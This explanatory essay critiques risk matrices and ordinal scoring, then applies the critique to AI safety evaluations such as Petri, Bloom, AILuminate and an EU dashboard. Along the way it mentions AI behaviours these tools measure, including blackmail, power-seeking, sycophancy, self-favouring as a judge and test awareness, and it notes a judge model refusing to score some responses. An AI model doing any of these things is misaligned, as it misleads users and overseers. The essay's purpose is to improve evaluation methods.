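A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a risk level in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk the higher rating. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe events are rarer.

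Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain this last result with a two-by-two matrix. Frequency and severity run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 are High. A risk is Medium if exactly one of the two is High, and Low if neither is. In their example, frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. An event with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is Medium, with a risk of 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. An event with 0.375 on both scales is Low, although its risk is about 0.14. Every Medium risk here is smaller than every Low one, so a manager who deals with the Mediums first gets the priorities backwards. Worse events are often rarer in practice, because organisations try hardest to prevent them.

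Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but every infection the matrix rated medium was still a larger risk than those it rated low. They found reversals only after adding four artificial cases based on a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope here, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

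This is less reassuring than it seems, because only the frequencies came from data. The researchers judged each severity and scored it as a power of ten, from 10 to 100,000. On these numbers, TT virus, which they put in the lowest severity category, is 30 times as large a risk as HIV. If they had given HIV a severity of 10 million instead of 100,000, HIV would be the larger risk.

Douglas Hubbard and Dylan Evans argued more broadly in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) that the benefits people see in scoring methods are probably illusory in most cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) cites Hubbard and others for the finding that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. If raters use only 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, the product of two ratings runs from 4 to 16 instead of 1 to 25 and never reaches a cutoff of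 20.

Engineers had a similar dispute over failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product can fail. In the traditional version, they rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. A deadly failure rated 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a nuisance rated 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. Krisper objects that the severity scale ranks annoyances and threats to life together, and that making a hazard easier to detect can greatly reduce the number even though the hazard is just as severe.

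In 2019 the American and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. Multiplication is still used elsewhere. *Applying HFMEA to reduce the incidence of puerperal infection after cesarean section*, a hospital analysis, multiplied severity and probability ratings from 1 to 4 and treated products of 8 or more as high-risk. Frequent infections without an outbreak reached 8, while a rare outbreak with more than five cases scored only 4.

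### When a coarse score is good enough

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, says that matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, though they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Britain's National Health Service requires a matrix to be simple and to give consistent results when staff in different jobs use it, but this requirement isn't evidence that matrices do give consistent results. Vatanpour and colleagues also quote an international standard that describes matrices as quick and easy to use, but lists significant variation between raters among their limitations.

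In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, Jones, a critic of these scores, says that it is fine to rate things on ordinal scales but not to multiply the ratings. He created a method for quantifying risk, so he has a stake in the question.

Speed is a good reason to use a coarse score for screening, when the aim is only to pick out systems that need a closer look. Even multiplying the tier scores can work if the cutoff is low enough. In the earlier table, a cutoff of 4 misses the combination of Low likelihood and High severity, which has 100 expected deaths. A cutoff of 3 catches every combination with 10 or more expected deaths and leads to one unnecessary review, for High likelihood with Low severity. The products would still be a bad way to rank the systems selected for review.

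An organisation has to test a screen on cases where it already knows the answer to show that the screen works. *Comparison of Scoring Systems for Invasive Pests Using ROC Analysis* (Makowski and Mittinty, 2010) does this for plant pests, comparing ways of combining ordinal scores by how well they separate harmful species from harmless ones. A company could run ARC or CORTEX on systems that later caused incidents and on similar ones that didn't, then count how many of each the tool would have flagged.

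### Repairs and the evidence they need

An analyst can keep the simplicity of tier numbers by adding scores on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if scores rise by one for every tenfold increase, adding them is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. In the earlier example, each likelihood step is tenfold and each severity step is a hundredfold, so the likelihood scores should be 1, 2, 3 and the severity scores 1, 3, 5. Low likelihood with High severity then scores 6 and Medium with Medium scores 5, and each extra point means ten times as many expected deaths. Adding the original tier numbers gives both combinations a 4.

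Car engineers already add scores in this way. Krisper describes how the safety standard ISO 26262 adds ratings for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the hazard (1 to 4) and difficulty of control (1 to 3), all based on logarithmic scales. A total of 6 or less calls only for ordinary quality management, and each point from 7 to 10 brings stricter requirements. Multiplying the ratings wouldn't reliably separate totals of 6 from totals of 7, because ratings of 2, 2 and 2 (total 6) and ratings of 1, 4 and 2 (total 7) both have a product of 8.

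An analyst choosing logarithmic scores needs evidence of how many times worse or more likely each tier is than the one below. The tiers also need clear boundaries. Krisper points out that ISO 26262's examples separate situations that occur "a few times a year" from those that occur "once a month or more often", without saying where six times a year belongs. Wide tiers also hide differences. BCS's *risk assessment frames of reference* gives the example of a scale with tenfold steps, which treats potential losses of $12,000 and $95,000 as equal.

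Krisper prefers to replace the tiers with a range for the probability and another for the loss. Suppose experts estimate that one event has a probability of 0.03% to 0.3% and would kill 30,000 to 300,000 people, while a second has a probability of 0.3% to 3% and would kill 300 to 3,000. The expected deaths then run from 9 to 900 for the first event and from 0.9 to 90 for the second. Although these ranges overlap, the first event has a 95% probability of being the larger risk if the experts' four ranges are 90% intervals, the errors are independent and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

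This repair requires the strongest evidence. The ranges should come from incident records or from experts whose past estimates have proved reliable, and the analyst has to consider whether the errors are related. An expert who overestimates every probability, for instance, inflates both risks. For AI harms without precedent, a range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to rank the risks, but unlike a score of 3, it shows how little is known.

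A lookup table avoids arithmetic by stating the output level for every combination of inputs. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains guidance for European food safety assessors, describes a matrix as this kind of table and warns that matrices have significant weaknesses. The table requires no assumptions about the size of the gaps between tiers or where zero lies, but its designers have to justify every cell. They should check that the output never falls when an input rises, and test the table on cases whose risk they know. Krisper adds one of Cox's rules, that a small change in the inputs should not move a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest.

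A table built for one set of tiers may be wrong for another. Krisper shows that when each input is divided into three equally wide ranges, only one three-level table satisfies all of Cox's rules, and that table rates Low likelihood with High severity as Low. In the earlier example with tenfold and hundredfold steps, the same combination ties for the third-largest risk among the nine combinations. Tables also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Two three-level scales need nine cells, but ARC's twelve dimensions would need 531,441, so a tool of that size needs a rule such as taking the highest score.

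## Averaging evaluation ratings and benchmark grades

Evaluators of AI models often have thousands of ratings to work with. Many now come from an AI judge, a language model that rates another model's answer or a whole conversation, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Human raters can do the same job, but they are slower and cost more. The evaluator writes a rubric describing what to look for, the judge returns a number with its reasons, and the evaluator averages these numbers to get the model's mean score.

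Averaging scores assumes that they are equally spaced, and rubrics often give little reason to think they are. Safety Research's *Scorer*, the documentation for the original version of the auditing tool Petri, gives an example rubric for power-seeking that runs from "1 (no power-seeking)" to "10 (active power acquisition attempts)". It describes only the two ends, which leaves the meaning of a 4 or a 7 up to the judge.

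### What three evaluation tools report

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools, a second is the target, and a third is the judge. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and the judge rates each from 1 to 10.

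Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports means on a scale from 0 to 1. Two auditors ran all 181 seeds on each model, and three judges rated the 362 transcripts, which gives 1,086 scores per model on each dimension. Anthropic warns that the means are mainly meaningful in relative terms, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave. If only 18 of the 181 seeds allowed blackmail, a model that got the worst score on all 18 and the best on the rest would average 0.10.

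Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* likewise advises users to compare differences between runs instead of absolute scores. This removes a constant bias, such as a judge that gives everyone one point too many, but it doesn't correct for uneven steps. A rise from 2 to 3 still counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9, even if the actual changes differ in size.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that generates many scenarios to measure one behaviour. Its judge also rates transcripts from 1 to 10, but the main result is the share rated 7 or above, and the mean is optional. In Anthropic's results for 16 models, Claude Opus 4.5's share was 0% for delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's delusions) and 43% for favouring itself when it was meant to be a neutral judge.

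AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports results as grades, which are bands from Poor to Excellent. Its evaluator marks each response only as violating or not violating a safety standard. The grade depends on how the percentage of violations compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons calculates the overall grade from the responses to all prompts, not by averaging the grades for separate hazards.

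| Tool | Rating of each item | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | 1–10 on each dimension | Mean, published on a 0–1 scale |
| Bloom | 1–10 for one behaviour | Share at 7 or above |
| AILuminate | Violation or no violation | One of five bands |

AILuminate doesn't need to decide how far apart severity ratings should be, but it counts every violation equally, whether the response is mildly offensive or helps someone build a weapon.

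### The same mean from mild and severe faults

Suppose a judge rates 100 transcripts from each of two models, with 10 as the worst rating:

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 10 | Mean | Share at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 0 | 1.90 | 0% |
| Model B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.90 | 10% |

Model A nearly always has a slight fault (scored 2), while Model B is usually faultless (1) but behaves as badly as possible (10) one time in ten. Their mean scores are equal only because equal spacing makes the distance from 2 to 10 eight times the distance from 1 to 2. If the behavior a judge scores 10 is worse than this spacing implies, B is the worse model.

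Evaluators should therefore publish the share of severe ratings alongside the mean. The share alone can also mislead. If all of A's ratings rose to 6, its mean would more than triple, but its share at 7 or above would stay at zero. Fernandez and colleagues also cite evidence that reducing an ordinal outcome to two categories can make estimates much less precise.

Estimating how often severe ratings occur takes a large sample because they are rare. Ten cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%, and zero cases in 100 are compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%. An evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

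Combining repeated runs into one score can hide severe ratings before anyone computes their share. Bloom averages repeated runs of a scenario by default, according to its current documentation (Meridian Labs, *Evaluation*), but users can choose the median, the most common score or the maximum instead. If five runs score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, the mean is 2.8, the median is 1 and the maximum is 10. An evaluator who applies a cut-off of 7 to the mean finds no severe behaviour, but applying it to each run shows severe behaviour in 20% of them.

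### How well judges agree

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which they say is probably part of the reason those models did well.

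With only 40 transcripts, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.93. It also doesn't measure the spacing between ratings, because Spearman correlation depends only on order. Squaring all of a judge's ratings would give the same correlation.

Because Bloom uses a cut-off, Gupta and colleagues care most about agreement at the extremes of the scale, where Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed best. But a cut-off of 7 is most sensitive to disagreements over whether a transcript scores 6 or 7, so good agreement at the extremes is reassuring only if most transcripts score there.

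Each judge also rated the same 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a lot, especially on transcripts with higher average scores. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

When they reran the scenarios themselves, the ratings varied most for scenarios with middling averages. Part of this pattern is unavoidable. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings with a mean of m can have a standard deviation of at most

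√[(m − 1)(10 − m)],

which is 4.5 for a mean of 5.5 but only 2.1 for a mean of 1.5.

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. In one Bloom experiment, researchers instructed a model to become steadily peppier during a conversation. It scored about six points higher than the normal version with the other auditors, but only about one point higher with GPT-5. In a self-preference experiment, the ranking of four Claude models changed considerably with the auditor's reasoning effort, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

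The dashboard for the European Union's code of practice used two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score responses. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* measures their agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two judges reached 0.83 on 12,039 responses. On a sample of 95 responses, two people reached 0.82 with each other, and people and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.78. For harmful manipulation, however, people agreed less with GPT-5.6 Luna (0.66) than with each other (0.79). Agreement was perfect for loss of control, but it was measured on only five responses. Sonnet refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, and a judge may be most likely to refuse the worst material.

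RAND, a research organisation, lists bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts as problems with existing AI judges, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Evaluators therefore have good reason to check a judge on the kind of material it will rate.

### Testing the steps against human judgments

Linearity tests work much better here than on companies' risk tiers. An evaluator with thousands of transcripts can ask people to rate the severity of a sample, then check whether each extra point from the AI judge corresponds to the same increase in severity.

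The human judgments have to measure a quantity, such as how many instances of a specified minor fault would be as bad as the behaviour in the transcript. If people instead rate severity from 1 to 10, a straight-line relationship between their ratings and the AI judge's scores shows only that both use the scale in similar ways. Both could be giving similar high scores to the worst cases, even when those cases differ greatly in severity. Another option is to use task outcomes, such as how much data an agent deleted. Bloom can't supply these because it simulates users and tools, but a test with real software could.

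The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of transcripts at each rating. High ratings are often rare, so a random sample may contain very few of them. Choosing transcripts by rating doesn't bias the average severity at each rating.
2. Have at least two people judge each transcript without seeing the AI judge's score.
3. Fit the rating once as a number and once as separate categories, and compare the two models. A monotonic model can then estimate the gaps.
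4. Allow for prompts. Transcripts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number from different prompts.
5. Give each judge its own gaps, and test whether they differ.

The last three steps fit into one model. For a transcript from prompt p that judge j rated k,

severity = m_jk + u_p + error,

where m_jk is the average severity for that judge and rating, and u_p is the effect of the prompt. Equal spacing means that m_jk = a_j + b_j × k, a straight line for each judge.

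With 300 transcripts at each rating, the difference between two neighbouring gaps has a standard error of σ√(6/300), or 0.14σ. The evaluator then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40σ, compared with 3.9σ for four models in each company risk tier. Clustering weakens the test. If each prompt supplies m transcripts at the same rating and their severities have a correlation of ρ, the sample size effectively shrinks by a factor of

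1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five transcripts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 300 transcripts then provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the detectable difference rises to 0.69σ.

Repeated ratings of one transcript aren't new evidence about severity, so the evaluator shouldn't count them as separate transcripts. But averaging them reduces the judge's random errors, which can obscure the steps between scores. The test should use ratings in the same form as the evaluation, so if the published score will average five judgments of each transcript, the test should too.

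If human severity scores don't rise in a straight line with the judge's ratings, the evaluator can replace each rating with the average severity people assign to transcripts with that rating, and then average those values. Suppose people assign average severities of 0, 1 and 40 to transcripts that the judge rated 1, 2 and 10. Model A then averages 0.9 and model B averages 4. The severities apply only to the judge and rubric used, so changing either means repeating the calibration.

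Clustering also affects comparisons between models. Petri's 1,086 scores per model come from 181 seeds, six from each. A simple way to compare two models is to average each model's six scores for each seed, subtract one model's average from the other's, and compute the standard error from the 181 differences. This accounts for correlation within a seed and for both models having the same seeds. It doesn't show how the result would change with different auditors or judges.

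### False alarms, misses and reversals

When Liddell and Kruschke warn against averaging ordinal ratings, they treat each rating as a slice of a hidden, normally distributed severity. All three of the errors they describe can happen on a five-point scale with cut-offs at 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Error | Hidden mean and standard deviation, first model | Second model | Mean ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1.18 and 1.56 |
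| Miss | 0 and 1 | −1.4 and 2 | 1.18 and 1.18 |
| Reversal | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 2 | 1.18 and 1.38 |

The errors occur because the lowest rating covers everything below the first cut-off. The second model's responses vary more, and its unusually harmless ones can't get less than a 1, while its unusually bad ones can get a 4 or a 5. A larger sample makes the false alarm more likely. With 100 ratings of each model, a standard test would show a difference more than 90% of the time, although the hidden means are equal.

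One reply is that the hidden mean may be the wrong thing to measure. In the reversal, the second model gets a rating of 3 or more for 10.6% of its responses, compared with 2.3% for the first. A safety evaluator might reasonably call the second model riskier, and it has the higher mean rating. Its hidden mean is lower because it also gives responses that are more harmless than they need to be for a rating of 1.

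The normal distribution is also an assumption. Stretching the hidden scale can reverse the order of the means on it without changing any ratings, as Bond and Lang show for happiness. Defenders of averaging can add that it often works well enough in practice, as it did in Fernandez and colleagues' simulation of a single effect.

Liddell and Kruschke are right that mean ratings are an unreliable guide to the means of the underlying variable. For AI risk, though, the stronger objection is that a mean, whether of the ratings or of the underlying variable, can hide how often severe behaviour occurs.

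### What ordinal regression adds

Liddell and Kruschke recommend fitting a model of the cut-offs instead of averaging the codes. Fernandez and colleagues describe the proportional odds model as probably the most common method of this kind. It can be written as

log[P(rating above k) / P(rating k or below)] = βx − θ_k.

Evaluators estimate the cut-offs θ_k from the data, so they don't have to assume equal spacing. They can also give each judge its own cut-offs, to allow for strict and lenient judges, and add an effect for each prompt.

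However, β is the same at every cut-off, so a change in x multiplies the odds of a rating above 1 and the odds of a rating above 6 by the same amount. Fernandez and colleagues note that real data often violate this assumption. The ratings of models A and B from the earlier example violate it badly, since A's odds of a rating above 1 are 81 times B's, but only B ever gets a rating above 2.

With a single β, A would appear worse than B. A random transcript from A does get a higher rating than a random one from B 81% of the time, and a lower one only 10% of the time, but this is a poor guide to which model is more dangerous. An evaluator can instead let β vary between cut-offs and report each model's predicted share of severe ratings. Calculating a single average would still require deciding how bad each rating is.

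### Capability on a continuous scale

Item response models avoid tiers altogether. They come from educational testing, where students may take tests of different difficulty. In a common version, the chance that a model with capability C succeeds on an item is

P = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))],

where D is the item's difficulty and a determines how sharply success rises with capability. The analyst estimates all three from the results. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

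The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model a single capability score.

Suppose a benchmark has D = 110 and a = 0.2. Models that score 100, 110 and 120 on the capability scale then succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. On this benchmark, each step of ten points multiplies the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, anywhere on the scale. Numbering risk tiers 1, 2, 3, 4 doesn't guarantee that the steps between them are equal in any such sense.

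The zero and the size of the unit are still arbitrary. Adding 50 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D and halving every a. A score of 120 therefore doesn't mean 20% more capability than a score of 100.

Even the equal spacing depends on the chosen curve. If the analyst stretched the upper part of the capability scale and changed the curve to match, the predictions would stay the same but the gaps would change. An AI model that gets everything right also has no finite capability estimate without harder tests or an added assumption, as happened with the hardest cyber range.

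Most importantly, the units measure performance on benchmarks, not harm. A rise from 100 to 110 might mean a model does better schoolwork, while a rise from 110 to 120 might let it break into a hospital's computers. An analyst who wants to average risk still has to estimate the loss at each capability level.

### Average and worst-case scores

The EU dashboard shows how much a mean can hide even when the underlying scores run from 0 to 100. It tests models under several rewordings of each harmful request and in a simulated deployment. For all 18 models, the worst-case score, which uses only each item's lowest result, is 14 to 37 points below the average. These three had almost identical averages:

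| Model | Rewordings | Simulated deployment | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Gemma and Qwen did worse in the simulated deployments than on the rewordings. Llama did equally well in both, but its much lower worst-case score suggests that it often failed on different items under different conditions. This inconsistency matters because a determined attacker can keep rewording a request.

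The ranking changes much less than the scores. Of the 153 pairs of models, only five switch order under worst-case scoring, and two of those involve Llama 3.1 8B. A user who only wants to know which models are generally safer gets nearly the same answer from either column.

The worst-case score also depends on how many conditions the evaluator tries. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time under each of five conditions, and a failure scores 0 and a success 100. If it always fails on the same items, its average and worst-case scores are both 90. If the failures are independent, its worst-case score is 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59. Adding more conditions would lower it further without any change in the model.

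Scoring errors also matter more, because one wrongly low score can determine an item's result. Some of the rewordings changed the request. A human rater found that 83% of 96 sampled transformations preserved the original harm, but only four of the eight paraphrases about manipulation did.

### What grading bands hide

The dashboard also gives each score one of fifteen grades, from F− to A+. Its published scores fit equal bands, each 6.67 points wide. Anthropic's score of 73.3 for cyber offence is a B, the same grade as OpenAI's overall score of 67.5, which is almost six points lower. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is only 0.2 points higher than its cyber offence score, but it is a B+.

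Because the bands are equally wide, assigning equally spaced numbers to these letters recovers the original score to within about 3.3 points. This doesn't mean that each point on the dashboard represents the same amount of harm.

A letter grade also means little unless the reader knows how the scores were aggregated. On these bands, Llama 3.1 8B gets a B for its average and a D+ for its worst case. Anthropic's overall B+ in the dashboard overview appears to be a worst-case grade. Its two models' worst-case scores are about 73, while their averages of 88 and 90 would both earn an A. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

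AILuminate's bands are much less even. A system is Good if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, Fair up to three times and Poor beyond that. Very Good means less than half as many, and Excellent requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The report on GPT-4o mini in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives the resulting cut-offs for each hazard:

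| Grade | Violations, weapons | Violations, hate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | 0.1–12.2% | 0.1–5.6% |
| Good | 12.2–36.6% | 5.6–16.7% |
| Fair | 36.6–73.2% | 16.7–33.3% |
| Poor | Above 73.2% | Above 33.3% |

A system that violates the standard on 20% of prompts is graded Good for weapons but Fair for hate. Scoring the grades 1 to 5 would also distort the percentages within one hazard. For hate, the midpoints of neighbouring bands are 2.8, 8.3, 13.9 and 41.7 percentage points apart, so the last gap is about 15 times the first.

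The bands can also hide real differences between systems. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, eight of the 15 systems are graded Good, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Readers can't rank these eight from the grades alone, even though the official test has 12,000 private prompts, enough to measure fairly small differences if the evaluator is accurate.

Relative grades make trends harder to read. The reference comes from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If a later version used better small models as its reference, an unchanged system could drop a grade.

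The opposite happens when the reference is weak. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, an unfinished benchmark in Chinese, gives a Very Good grade on weapons to systems with up to 29.8% violating responses. The cut-offs imply that the reference system violated the standard on about 60% of those prompts. A system that violated it on every prompt would still be graded Fair, because its rate would be only 1.7 times the reference's.

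An analyst who wants an average across hazards should therefore use the violation percentages and choose a weight for each hazard. Averaging the grades would mix each system's performance with the reference system's weaknesses.
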